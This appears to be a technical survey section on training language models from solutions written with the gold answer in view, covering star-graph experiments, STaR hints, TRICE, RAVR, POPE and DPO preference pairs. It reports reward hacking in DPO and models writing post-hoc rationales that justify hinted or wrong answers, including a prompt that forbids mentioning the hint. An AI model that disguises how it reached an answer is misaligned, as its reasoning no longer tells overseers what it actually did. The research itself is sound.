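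Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer, a pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which has a different architecture, on 200,000 graphs of each shape. With ordinary teacher forcing, all three found the right path about as often as picking a branch at random would. The table gives the percentage of new graphs that GPT-2 Large solved. The path lengths include the start, and the third row counts only the first node.

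| | 2 paths of 5 nodes | 2 paths of 20 | 5 paths of 5 | 10 paths of 5 | 20 paths of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of branch | 50 | 50 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Teacher forcing | 48.9 | 49.2 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| Trained on the first node only | 50.2 | 50.4 | 18.9 | 10.4 | 4.5 |
| Path written in reverse | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| No correct prefix in training | 99.9 | 0.0 | 99.0 | 97.8 | 0.0 |

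To check that the models relied on the lookup, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave them a randomly chosen first node. On all but the widest graphs, the models followed that branch to its end at least 95% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. The models therefore fail by choosing the wrong first node, not by accumulating errors in the steps after it.

The third row shows that the first step is hard on its own and that the lookup doesn't cause the difficulty. The lookup does take away the help that the rest of the path could have given.

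Reversing the target to 9, 22, 40, 7 solves the problem without changing the loss. The model can then find each node from the previous one with a single lookup, and that sequence of lookups is the right method. The two smaller models also came close to 100% with reversed targets, except on the graphs with 20 branches.

For the last row, Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the solution in the model's input with identical dummy tokens, so the model had to predict every node from the graph alone. GPT-2 Large then learned the nodes nearest the goal first and worked backward from there. This result is good evidence that the correct prefix had been the obstacle, but the method isn't a dependable remedy, since the small transformer solved only the simplest graphs with it and Mamba solved none.

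### What work from 2025 and 2026 has changed

*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the basic failure, with accuracy staying at 50% on two-branch graphs however much training data was used. Training the model to also predict one token further ahead raised accuracy to 100% with 500,000 examples. On the logic task 3-SAT, predicting seven tokens at once raised accuracy from 10.4% to 87.5%, but on the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, multi-token prediction raised it only from 60.3% to 64.9%.

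Predicting several tokens doesn't always suffice. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), it failed on graphs with five paths of five nodes, while training the model to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they appear gave perfect accuracy. In *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026), diffusion language models, which can fill in tokens in orders other than left to right, were nearly perfect on graphs of the same size.

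Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, showed that the objective needn't change. In one variant, the training prompt names a random node on the correct branch instead of the branch's last node. Sometimes that node is close to the start, so the model can learn a short trace before a long one. Mixing graphs of different sizes also worked, as did replacing some nodes in the prefix with random ones, which resembles scheduled sampling. The random-goal variant leaves the lookup available for later nodes, so Frydenlund concludes that one doesn't have to prevent the cheat, as long as the data break the hard step into easier ones. These methods worked only on small graphs, and under conditions closer to the original experiment, the random-goal variant succeeded in 3 of 20 runs.

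In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) showed that models can learn the first step if the branches are short enough. They trained models to name only the first node and varied the number of nodes on each branch, not counting the start. A small transformer succeeded with three nodes but not four. Bachmann and Nagarajan's shortest branches had four, so the results are compatible. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B managed five, and GPT-5.4 managed seven with a few examples in the prompt and its written reasoning switched off. After only 20 training updates, models trained to write out the backward trace before answering solved graphs that needed 20 steps.

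Which steps are hard also depends on what the model has already learned. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) had a model memorise the edges of one very large star graph, instead of listing a new graph in every prompt. After ordinary next-token training, the model could find paths it had never seen in full. On graphs with up to 50,000 nodes, it could predict the first node of such a path even when the path-finding examples trained only that node. During memorisation, the model had learned to represent nodes on the same branch similarly, so it could match the goal to a first node without tracing the path.

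### How far the comparison with a gold answer goes

A correct prefix and a gold answer in the prompt both provide information that makes a training target easy to produce. A model given 40 needs one lookup to write 22, and a generator given the gold answer 4 can write "Try x = 4" for the cubic equation without searching. In both cases the text is correct but omits the search that someone without the information would have needed.

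The comparison is imperfect because the star-graph student receives the prefix and learns to rely on it, while with answer-conditioned data only the generator receives the gold answer. The student therefore can't learn to copy the answer from the prompt. But when it has to predict the 4 in "Try x = 4", it is in much the same position as a model choosing the first node. The target depends on a computation that it can't yet do, and the loss provides little signal for learning it. The student can easily learn which numbers tend to appear there, just as the star-graph models learned to name one of the start's neighbours.

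The two cases become more alike once the solution has stated the answer, because teacher forcing then includes the answer in the student's input for every later token. For example, after "Try x = 4", the student only has to learn to substitute 4 and simplify. Nearly half of Lee and colleagues' answer-conditioned solutions stated the answer early, so for most of each of those solutions, the student was learning to continue from an answer it would normally have to find. If the student guesses wrongly when it has to find the answer itself, it may continue from that guess, as the star-graph models did when given the wrong first node.

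The star graph does not show that answer-conditioned text is worse than answer-blind text. A model that picks one of five branches at random is right a fifth of the time. Rejection sampling would keep exactly those attempts, which would be identical to the reference paths, so a student would learn no more from them than from the reference paths. Hiding the answer from the generator helps only if the generator writes down how it found the answer. A generator that sees the answer could also write the backward trace 9, 22, 40, which would pass the recoverability test.

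## Writing solutions with the answer in view

Rejection sampling leaves out every problem that the generator never solves. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, proposed showing the generator the gold answer, but only for the problems it had failed. Their method, the Self-Taught Reasoner, needs a pretrained model, a set of questions with gold answers, and about ten examples of written reasoning. Each round has five steps:

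1. The model reads the examples and a question, then writes a rationale (its reasoning in words) and an answer.
2. The builder keeps the rationales that end in the gold answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the builder adds a hint and asks again. On a multiple-choice question, the hint is the word "CORRECT" next to the right option.
4. The builder keeps the new rationales that reach the gold answer and removes the hint from their prompts.
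5. The builder trains the original pretrained model on both sets of rationales, and the newly trained model writes the rationales for the next round.

Zelikman and colleagues call the hinted part of this loop rationalization. In one of their examples, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the hint marks "grocery cart" as the correct answer. They remove the mark before training, so the text reads as if the model had worked out the answer. If the mark stayed in, the student would learn to look for it.

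### What the hints achieved in 2022

Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and ran the method with and without hints.

| | Accuracy without hints | Accuracy with hints | Training questions with a usable rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge, five options) | 68.8% | 72.5% | 69.7% without hints, 86.7% with |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 10.1% | 10.7% | 25.0% without hints, 28.7% with |

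Current models are far stronger, so these scores are mainly of historical interest. The comparison between the two columns is still useful, though only the first row is very informative. On GSM8K, the hints added rationales for about 0.5% of the training problems, or roughly 37, and the run with hints also had ten more rounds of training. The 0.6-point difference is about eight test problems.

Hints helped most visibly with addition, where the model had to add two numbers and write out the working column by column. With hints, a single round raised its accuracy on two-digit sums from less than 1% to 32%. It also learned to add numbers of several lengths at once, whereas without hints it generally had to master each length before it made progress on the next. Addition suits hints because a wrong carry almost always produces a wrong total, so checking the answer also checks most of the working.

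Zelikman and colleagues also tried sampling more varied attempts instead of giving a hint. This produced more right answers with wrong reasoning, and the resulting models were worse than those trained without hints or extra sampling. Later researchers with stronger models got the opposite result.

### Right answers with empty reasoning

An appendix to *STaR* lists types of bad rationale that passed the filter because they ended in the right answer. Some only restated the question. In one example, the model wrote that the answer must be something one gets from learning about science, that learning about science increases knowledge, and that the answer is therefore "increased knowledge". Others gave no argument, and some offered a true but useless fact. When asked what a small dog is likely to be barking up after a squirrel ran home, the model wrote "Squirrels are not small dogs" and concluded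 that the answer was a tree.

Only one type on the list depends on the hint. In some runs, Zelikman and colleagues left hints in part of the training data so the model wouldn't forget how to use them. The model then learned that the hinted option was always right. When asked where Billy might have been while he waited for his wife to arrive from France, the model explained that people wait for flights at airports, then gave the hinted answer, "train station".

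The other types could have come from either half of the method, and the paper doesn't report how often each half produced them. Crowdworkers who compared rationales preferred the trained model's to the original model's. But that trained model had learned without hints, so the result doesn't show how hints affect the quality of reasoning.

### Two different distributions

Zelikman and colleagues described the hint as a way to reach p(r | x, y), the distribution of rationales r given the question x and the gold answer y. This distribution has an exact definition. A model that writes a rationale and then an answer produces the pair with probability p(r | x) p(y | x, r). One can also write the probability of the same pair as p(y | x) p(r | x, y). Setting the two equal and dividing by p(y | x) gives Bayes' rule:

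$$p(r\mid x,y)=\frac{p(r\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,r)}{p(y\mid x)},\qquad p(y\mid x)=\sum_{r}p(r\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,r)$$

Each rationale's new probability is its probability without the gold answer in view, multiplied by how often it leads to that answer, then rescaled so that the probabilities of all rationales sum to 1.

Rejection sampling draws from exactly this distribution. The model writes rationale r with probability p(r | x), and the attempt then passes the filter with probability p(y | x, r). The product is the numerator. The denominator is the share of all attempts that pass, so dividing by it gives the make-up of the kept set. On average the builder needs 1/p(y | x) attempts for each solution kept. (STaR always took the most likely next token instead of sampling, so its unhinted half only approximates this.)

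A hinted generator samples from a different distribution, q(r | x, h), where h is the text of the hint and any accompanying instruction. This is the model's ordinary next-token prediction on a longer prompt, and it need not follow Bayes' rule. To follow it, the model would have to weight each rationale by how often it leads to the gold answer when that answer is hidden. The model may instead imitate how people justify a conclusion they already know. The difference is clearest for rationales that the model would never write unaided. Their probability stays at zero under Bayes' rule, but a hint can make them common, as with "Try x = 4" in the cubic equation.

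### When a hint beats a filter

Suppose a question has five options and a model reasons soundly in 10% of its attempts, which always leads it to the right answer. In the other 90% it writes something plausible and picks an option at random, so it guesses correctly in 18% of all attempts. Filtering for correct answers therefore keeps 28% of the attempts. Giving the model the answer as a hint lets the builder keep all of them. The table shows two possible outcomes per 1,000 attempts.

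| | Sound and right | Unsound but right | Wrong | Sound share of what is kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, no hint | 100 | 180 | 720 | 36% |
| Hint that doubles sound reasoning to 20% | 200 | 800 | 0 | 20% |
| Hint that raises sound reasoning to 50% | 500 | 500 | 0 | 50% |

The hint gives the dataset a larger share of sound solutions only if it raises the rate of sound reasoning above 36%. At 20%, it doubles the number of sound solutions, but four fifths of the solutions in the dataset justify the answer without sound reasoning. The builder could get the same 200 sound solutions from 2,000 unhinted attempts, along with only 360 unsound ones.

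The break-even point falls as lucky guesses become more likely. If the answer is a number that a guess hits once in 1,000 tries, about 99% of the filtered solutions are sound, and a hint can hardly improve on that. If the model reasons soundly in only 1% of attempts, the break-even point is 91% for the numerical question and 5% for the five-option one. Hints are therefore most likely to help on hard multiple-choice questions, where most solutions that pass the filter reached the answer by luck. When the model never solves a problem with a numerical answer, filtering keeps almost nothing, and the choice is between using a hinted solution and leaving the problem out.

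In this arithmetic, a solution is good if its reasoning is sound. But a sound argument built backwards from the answer can still fail the recoverability test, so passing the break-even point is not enough to show that a hint helps the student.

### Wrong gold answers

Gold answers are sometimes wrong. Suppose 500 of 10,000 five-option questions have a wrong gold answer, and the same model attempts each question once. On a mislabelled question, sound reasoning leads to the true answer and fails the filter. Only a guess can match the wrong label, which happens in 18% of attempts, so filtering keeps 90 of the 500 mislabelled questions. A hinted model that follows its instructions justifies the wrong answer on nearly all 500.

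The gap between filtering and hinting grows as models improve. A model that reasons soundly 90% of the time matches the wrong label in only 2% of attempts, so filtering keeps 10 of the 500. A model shown the label still justifies nearly all 500, and a better model probably does so more convincingly.

STaR makes this worse for a strong model because it gives hints only after a failure. After allowing for lucky guesses, the 90% model fails on 760 of the 9,500 correctly labelled questions and 490 of the mislabelled ones. Wrong gold answers therefore rise from 5% of the original set to 39% of the questions that get a hint.

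Filtering protects less when the builder samples many times. With 16 attempts per question, the 10% model matches the wrong label at least once on 96% of the mislabelled questions, so nearly all of them stay in the dataset, each with a solution that matches the wrong label by chance. The builder could drop questions with a low success rate, but that would also remove hard questions. The problem occurs in CommonsenseQA, where the gold answer to the question about Billy is "train station". Zelikman and colleagues point out that "airport" fits as well, and the rationale quoted above had supported "airport".

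### Evidence on hinted rationales since STaR

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, trained Google's PaLM 2 models on the models' own filtered solutions to competition maths and programming problems. They left out STaR's hints because, in preliminary experiments, the hints caused a "substantial increase in false positive solutions" (right answers with incorrect reasoning). They don't say how large the increase was. They sampled 32 solutions to each maths problem without hints and kept at most ten correct ones. Training on these raised accuracy on the MATH test by about six points for both a small and a large model. It also beat training on human-written solutions, even when both training sets had the same problems and one solution for each.

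In 2026, *Can LLMs Reconstruct Why an Answer Is Correct?* compared rationales that models wrote with the answer in view against annotated reference reasoning. The questions came from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, which both require combining several facts. The rationales often didn't match the reference, even on questions the model could answer without help. They left out key facts, followed a faulty path, or added irrelevant steps. Giving the model the supporting evidence as well as the answer helped substantially on HotpotQA, but less, and inconsistently, on MuSiQue. The answer alone therefore doesn't reliably lead a model to the reasons behind it. However, a mismatch with the reference is not always an error, and the study didn't test student models trained on the rationales.

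A hint can also make a model misstate facts it gets right without one. Sharma, Gupta and Sadbhawna (2025), in *See, Think, Learn*, asked a model that reads images which of two pictured animals is camouflaged in a sandy desert. Without a hint, the model correctly matched the polar bear to snow and the lizard to sand, but then chose the wrong picture. When the prompt marked the right picture, the model wrote that the polar bear is adapted to a sandy desert instead of correcting which picture showed which animal.

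Sharma and colleagues' method drops these hints and keeps only rationales from correct unhinted attempts. It averaged 54.3% on four kinds of image question, against 51.2% for STaR. But it also asks for a description of the image first and adds explanations of why wrong options are wrong, which the model writes with the gold answer in view. An ablation without these two additions, which is little more than STaR without hints, scored 46.4% on language questions and 59.6% on commonsense questions, while STaR with hints scored 48.8% and 65.0%. This is some evidence that hints raise accuracy, at least on multiple-choice questions and with a weak model, although the paper argues against them.

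Other comparisons favour filtering, but the methods they compare differ in more than the hint. *Self-Training Meets Consistency* (Lee, Sakaguchi and Bak, 2024) compared STaR with rejection sampling on three multiple-choice datasets. With Llama 3 8B, rejection sampling led by 64.4% to 58.6% on logic questions from graduate entrance exams and by two to three points on the other two datasets, but it also drew 16 varied attempts per question. In *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023) reported a larger gap on GSM8K, with 77.9% for rejection sampling and 53.5% for STaR. They attribute STaR's lower score to its many training steps on a single fixed set of rationales, which the model memorised and then reproduced in the next round.

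Lee, Lee and colleagues' 2026 experiment with Qwen3-8B remains the cleaner test, and most of the damage in it came from the wording of the instruction. STaR's hint was only a mark beside an option, which may partly explain why it did so little visible harm.

Practice in justifying answers may not teach a model to reach them for the right reasons. In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) trained six small models to give either an answer alone or an answer followed by a human-written explanation. They then tested the models on examples where superficial cues, such as particular words, point to the wrong answer. Explanations tended to help when training data were scarce and to hurt when data were plentiful. On one such test, GPT-2 Medium gained 3.6 points with 1,000 examples, while BART-base lost 4.5 points with 10,000. The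 result shows that good explanations in the data don't guarantee that a student relies on the reasons they give, but it doesn't measure the effect of hinting, because people wrote these explanations and they came after the answer.

### Correcting for the hint

If a hinted generator draws from the wrong distribution, one can try to correct for the difference. Phan and colleagues start from the quantity a builder wants to raise, the probability that the model reaches the gold answer by any rationale. Its gradient, the direction in which to change the model's parameters, is

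$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{r\sim p_\theta(r\mid x,y)}\big[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(r\mid x)\big]$$

When the rationale determines the answer, this result supports drawing rationales from the Bayes distribution and training the model to make them more likely given the question alone. Samples from q(r | x, h) are not guaranteed to follow that distribution.

The standard correction is to weight each hinted rationale that reaches the gold answer by p(r | x)/q(r | x, h). A rationale that the model would rarely write unaided then gets little weight. Phan and colleagues used this weighting while also training the hinted generator, which they call the guide. In some runs the rationales shrank until they were empty. The weight is a product over tokens, and wherever the two distributions disagree, the typical factor is slightly below 1. At 0.98 per token, a rationale of 20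 tokens has a weight of 0.67 and one of 100 tokens has a weight of 0.13, so training favours short rationales.

With careful tuning they sometimes avoided this, but the guide then learned to write almost exactly what the unhinted model would have written, including the wrong steps, and paste in the correct answer at the end. In one run, the KL divergence between the guide and the unhinted model was 0.61 nats over all of the reasoning and 42.5 nats over the final-answer section. A guide that reasoned backwards from the answer would have differed throughout. The guide was specially trained, so an ordinary prompted model may not behave the same way. But the result shows that a text can stay close to the model's natural reasoning and end in the right answer even when the reasoning doesn't lead to that answer.

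Phan and colleagues' final method, TRICE, uses the hint only at the start, when the hinted guide writes one rationale to store for each problem. During training, the model repeatedly attempts the problem without the hint, and each correct attempt replaces the stored rationale. At a success rate of 28%, the first replacement takes 3.6 attempts on average. At 0.1%, the hinted rationale may stay throughout training, so the hint has the most influence on the hardest problems. TRICE scored 74.7% on GSM8K, below rejection sampling's 77.9%, but across a set of 27 varied reasoning tasks it scored 72.8%, compared with 64.6% for rejection sampling.

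### A defence of showing the answer

Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *RAVR*, argue that it is easier to explain why an answer is right than to find it, and that training should use this. They define the utility of a rationale as s(r) = p(y | x, r), the probability of the gold answer after that rationale. Its average without help is μ = p(y | x). Conditioning on the answer multiplies the probability of each rationale by s(r)/μ, and the average utility becomes

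$$\mathbb{E}_{r\sim p(r\mid x,y)}[s(r)] = \mu + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)}{\mu}$$

where Var(s) is the variance of s(r) over unaided rationales. The average therefore never falls, and it rises whenever some rationales are more useful than others. In the five-option example, sound reasoning has utility 1 and the rest 0.2, so the average rises from 0.28 to 0.49.

The proof is correct for the Bayes distribution, which rejection sampling draws from. Lin and colleagues apply it to a model with the answer in its prompt, as if that model sampled from the same distribution. So the proof doesn't establish that a hint helps.

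Their experiments are more convincing. They took 50 hard questions that Qwen3-1.7B had failed in eight attempts each, so filtering would have kept nothing. They then gave the model the answer and asked for the reasoning. GPT-5 judged over half of the resulting rationales to be coherent, with no sign that the model had seen the answer. In one case, the model without the answer picked hydroelectric power as the most constant renewable source. Given the gold answer, geothermal, it noted that hydropower varies with season and location and that geothermal plants can run continuously. The model evidently knew the relevant facts but had not examined the right option.

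RAVR trains one model to reason both with and without the gold answer in view. When the model sees the answer, it earns a reward if its reasoning makes that answer more probable than its unaided reasoning does on average. A second term trains the unaided reasoning to resemble the reasoning written with the answer, with more weight where the reward is high. The model also continues to train without the answer. A weakness of the reward is that simply stating the answer also makes it more probable. The prompt therefore asks for a first-person monologue with real intermediate steps and forbids any mention of having seen the answer. These instructions also make the answer's influence harder to detect afterwards.

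After training with RAVR on general questions, Qwen3-1.7B scored 40.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 35.4% for the best of four rival methods. The lead over six benchmarks was smaller, 44.8% to 43.5%, and after training on maths it was 45.0% to 44.3%. Without the reward for useful hinted reasoning, RAVR did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning. On maths, removing the term that trains the model to imitate hinted reasoning slightly improved the results. Lin and colleagues suggest that the answer adds little in maths beyond flagging errors.

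The trained model also wrote "wait" less often. Lin and colleagues read this as less hesitation, but it could also mean fewer checks, as in the two-door example. On maths the model wrote "alternatively" more often, which suggests it was still exploring.

### Starting from a partial solution

A builder with full reference solutions can help a model on hard problems without training it to write text that depends on the final answer. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) gives the model the opening of a human-written solution and lets it finish the rest. For the cubic equation, the opening could include the fact that any whole-number root must divide 60. The model would still have to test the divisors, recover from the ones that fail, and find the largest root.

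Qu and colleagues chose problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all of 128 attempts. For each one, they cut the reference solution at several evenly spaced points and took the shortest opening from which the model succeeded at least once. If none worked, they used a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution. They then ran reinforcement learning on an equal mix of problems with and without the opening, rewarding correct final answers. The model never trained on the human text as a target. When they trained on such solutions directly, the model either memorised them or ended up with a style between its own and the human one, and both outcomes were poor starting points for reinforcement learning.

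The share of hard problems the model could solve within eight attempts was about 13% higher than with easy problems mixed in instead. Single-attempt accuracy on competition benchmarks rose from 48% before training to as much as 58%, though ordinary reinforcement learning presumably accounts for part of that gain. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) describes a similar method that uses openings of several lengths for each problem and likewise excludes the borrowed text from training. Accuracy rose when the opening included the step that reveals the strategy.

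The model has to solve the original problem without the opening, so what it learns with help must carry over. Qu and colleagues attribute this transfer to the way reasoning models revisit earlier steps. While working from the opening, the model restates and re-examines it, which leads it through intermediate points it could also reach unaided. Once it has learned to finish from those points, it only has to reach one of them to solve the problem without help.

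They tested this by changing the instruction to tell the model to use the partial solution without repeating or paraphrasing it. The model then solved more problems when given a partial solution, but did worse on the same problems without one. Its success with partial solutions was therefore a poor guide to what it had learned to do alone.

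## Pairing informed responses with uninformed ones

If a generator fails a problem and then solves it with the gold answer in view, the builder can mark the solution as chosen and the failed attempt as rejected. This yields a preference pair even for the hardest problems. *Reflective Preference Optimization (RPO)* (2025) does something similar for models that read images. A teacher model compares the student's first response with the ground-truth response and writes a hint about the mistakes. The student then answers again with the hint in its system prompt, and DPO trains it to prefer the new answer to the old one.

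The weakness of this design is that only the chosen response was written with help, so any trace of that help also distinguishes it from the rejected one. *SPROUT* (2026), a method for training software agents, reports that agents given a hint based on test results often recite it, or quote test names and expected values from it. When the builder removes the hint, nothing in the training input explains those passages. Other traces are harder to spot, such as the absence of false starts in a maths solution. DPO can reward any of these traces just as it rewards correctness.

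### How well one feature predicts the label

Acc_f is how often feature f alone identifies the chosen response, counting ties as half. To derive it from p_c and p_r, the feature's rates among chosen and rejected responses, let a be the share of pairs in which only the chosen response has the feature, and b the share in which only the rejected response does. Ties make up the rest, so

$$\text{Acc}_f = a + \tfrac12(1-a-b) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12(a-b) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12(p_c - p_r)$$

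The last step works because pairs in which both responses have the feature add equally to p_c and p_r. If the feature is more common among rejected responses, its absence points to the chosen one, so the general form is ½ + ½|p_c − p_r|. Curci and colleagues prove this for responses sampled independently, but the argument here doesn't need independence. It also holds after filtering if one measures both rates in the remaining pairs.

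Suppose 80% of the chosen solutions, which were generated with the answer, lack backtracking, meaning that they never abandon a line of work and return to an earlier step. Of the rejected solutions, which were generated without the answer, 30% lack it. Picking the response without backtracking then matches the preference label 75% of the time. Suppose also that all the chosen solutions are correct, and that 40% of the rejected ones are too, because the builder labelled the pairs by whether the generator was given the answer and did not grade them. Picking the correct response then matches the label 80% of the time.

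Correctness is the better predictor here but is much harder to detect. A model can recognise backtracking from a few words, while recognising a correct solution may require solving the problem. Surface features also become more predictive when combined. Three independent features, each with rates of 80% and 30%, together identify the chosen response 90% of the time. Dropping every pair with a correct rejected response would raise the figure for correctness to 100% but leave the surface features about as predictive as before.

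Surface features can also limit what else the model learns from a pair. DPO weights a pair's gradient in proportion to σ(s(x, y_r) − s(x, y_c)), where s is the reward from the DPO loss. This weight is 0.5 when the two rewards are equal. If surface features alone put the chosen response's reward 4 above the rejected one's, the weight falls to 0.018. The pair then has less than a twentieth of its original influence, even if the model has learned nothing about correctness from it.

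An average over the whole dataset can hide the problem. Curci and colleagues show that the same formula applies within any group of prompts, such as maths or coding, and that opposite biases in two groups can cancel in the total. The average also understates the bias when a builder shows the answer only for the hardest fifth of the problems. With the rates above, and no difference on the other problems, the lack of backtracking predicts the label 75% of the time on the hard problems but only 55% of the time overall.

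### Two generators in fixed roles

To study the effect in training, Curci and colleagues took the prompts from an existing preference dataset, mainly instruction following, maths and coding. A judge model had ranked the dataset's original responses, which came from many models. Curci and colleagues replaced these responses with ones from two models of the same family and always marked the larger model's response as chosen. They trained several models with DPO on each version of the dataset and tested them on seven benchmarks. The table gives the average change in percentage points for the four models they tested most fully.

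| Model trained | Many generators, ranked by a judge | One fixed pair (average of five such pairs) | Nine generators, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma2-2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

During training, reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the chosen response the higher reward, was about 27% higher for the fixed pairs. The models were learning to predict the labels, but this barely improved their benchmark scores. Curci and colleagues call this reward hacking.

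They also looked for features that could explain it. In the pairs from the Qwen3 and Gemma families, the chosen response was the longer one 81% to 87% of the time, compared with 55% in the original data. The pairs from the OLMo 2 family had almost no length bias but still gave poor results. For one of those pairs, they trained a simple classifier on eleven formatting features of answers to GSM8K problems, including bold text and the marker before the final answer. It ranked a random chosen response above a random rejected one 83% of the time. For another pair of generators, which they picked to show how extreme the bias can be, the figure was 100%.

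Curci and colleagues didn't remove these features and retrain, so the evidence that the features caused the poor results is indirect. The original dataset also had a judge, which the fixed pairs lacked. The last column of the table controls for this difference by showing results for nine generators without a judge, where three of the four models improved over the fixed pairs. Most of that improvement was in instruction following. On GSM8K, the changes ranged from a loss of 3.11 points to a gain of 1.52, so the evidence for maths is weak.

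Curci and colleagues varied the size of the generators, not their access to an answer, so applying their results to data from generators that saw the gold answer is an inference. The formula still applies, but the amount of harm may be quite different, because one model's responses with and without the gold answer probably differ less in style than responses from two models of different sizes.

Adding more generators would also help less. In the nine-generator dataset, the models of middling ability wrote chosen responses in some pairs and rejected ones in others, so their habits didn't consistently mark either side. If nine generators instead wrote the chosen responses with the answer in view, and the same nine wrote the rejected ones without it, each model's own habits would cancel out, but the chosen responses would still carry traces of the answer. The builder would have to vary which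 side sees an answer to remove those traces.

### Small differences with large effects

The practice of always preferring the larger model's response comes from Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025). *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* proposes that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses even if both are worse than its own. Ordinary fine-tuning on weaker models' responses lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average score from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO that preferred those same responses over even worse ones raised the original score slightly, to 64.5. In a larger test, training that preferred a 3-billion-parameter model's responses over a 1.5-billion-parameter model's matched the results of Tülu 3, an open model whose developers had used much larger models and a GPT-4o judge. Fixed roles therefore don't always do badly, and the two papers differ in prompts, trained models and benchmarks.

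One of Geng and colleagues' smaller experiments gives a reason to be careful about surface features. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on responses with different numbers of bold section headings and then counted the headings in its answers to new prompts.

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Fine-tuning on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
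| DPO, 2 headings chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 3 | 6.1 |

Fine-tuning moved the model towards the examples, but DPO moved it in the direction of the difference between the chosen and rejected responses, far past both. If the chosen solutions backtrack once where the rejected ones backtrack twice, DPO could produce a model that hardly backtracks at all. In the last row, a feature that was equally common in chosen and rejected responses barely changed, which is reassuring.

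Correctness may be a small part of what a model learns from such pairs. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) took one model's responses to 3,500 maths problems and built four preference datasets, one for each combination of correct and incorrect chosen and rejected responses. DPO on any of the four raised a larger model's score from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%. Even training the model to prefer incorrect responses to correct ones helped, so something other than correctness produced much of the gain.

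When builders label pairs by model size, correctness can barely predict which response is chosen. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) compared such labels with gold answers. Only 17.6% to 23.6% of pairs had one right and one wrong answer, and among reasoning pairs of this kind, the label favoured the right answer about two thirds of the time. By the formula above, correctness would identify the chosen response only 53% to 54% of the time. Showing the gold answer to the generator of the chosen responses raises that figure a great deal, but it may improve how well surface features predict the chosen response even more.

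### The nearest tests

No published experiment appears to have varied only whether the generator of the chosen responses saw the gold answer, while keeping the model, problems, and rejected responses the same. The closest evidence comes from studies that used other kinds of help or different models.

*G-Zero* (Huang, Liu et al., 2026) trained one model to write questions with hints. A second model answered each question with and without the hint, and DPO then trained this second model to prefer the hinted answer, with the hint removed from the prompt. After two rounds, the average score rose from 33.95 to 35.43 for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 42.77 to 43.90 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Training a model to prefer informed responses to uninformed ones can therefore help. But the hints came from a model, not from gold answers, and over 70% of the pairs concerned advice, writing and other tasks without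 a single correct answer. The paper also did not compare these pairs with pairs in which neither answer had a hint.

Huang and colleagues also measured how much each hint lowered the probability of the model's own unhinted answer. They suspected that the hints with the largest effect often gave the solution away. On competition maths, where the base model scored 8.81%, training on the half of the pairs with the smallest effect raised the score to 11.78%, while training on the other half raised it to only 10.37%. The result fits their suspicion, though the gap is small and the score was highest, at 12.54%, when they dropped the pairs at both extremes.

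*More is Less* (Wang, Chen et al., 2025) compared sources of preference data for teaching models to refuse harmful requests. In one dataset, GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses and the model being trained, the student, wrote the rejected ones. The DPO loss dropped almost to zero within the first few steps, but the trained models remained easy to trick into harmful answers. Across three model families, the safest models came from data in which the student wrote both responses and a reward model ranked them. A simple classifier could separate GPT-4o's responses from the student's much more easily than it could separate the student's responses from each other. The source of the data made almost no difference on general benchmarks. This is an extreme case, because GPT-4o differs from a small student in many more ways than a model with the answer in its prompt differs from the same model without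 it.

### Other ways to build a pair

Builders can limit the problem by choosing both sides of the pair together. The table compares five designs.

| Chosen | Rejected | What separates them, apart from correctness | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written with the gold answer | Written without it | Every trace of the answer | Surface features can predict the label |
| Answer-blind and right | Answer-blind and wrong | Habits that go with success or failure | No pair if all attempts succeed or all fail |
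| Written towards the gold answer | Written towards a wrong answer | Signs of forcing a false conclusion | Neither text shows an honest search |
| Step from a reference solution | The same step with changed numbers | Nothing | The errors are artificial |
| Written by a person or stronger model | Written by the student | Every habit of the writer | The student may find the chosen text improbable |

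If both responses are written without access to the gold answer, and it is used only to grade them, the answer cannot leak into the text. *Q-Reflector* (2026) builds pairs this way for a model that checks whether an action on a computer screen worked. The student writes five responses per example, and responses with the right verdict are labeled chosen while those with the wrong verdict are labeled rejected. This produced 559 pairs from 880 examples, partly because many examples had no right response or no wrong one.

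Most of the missing pairs are for very easy or very hard problems. With 30 attempts per problem, a model that succeeds 10% of the time gets at least one right and one wrong attempt on 96% of problems. A model that succeeds 0.5% of the time does so on 14%. Builders are most tempted to show the answer on problems this hard.

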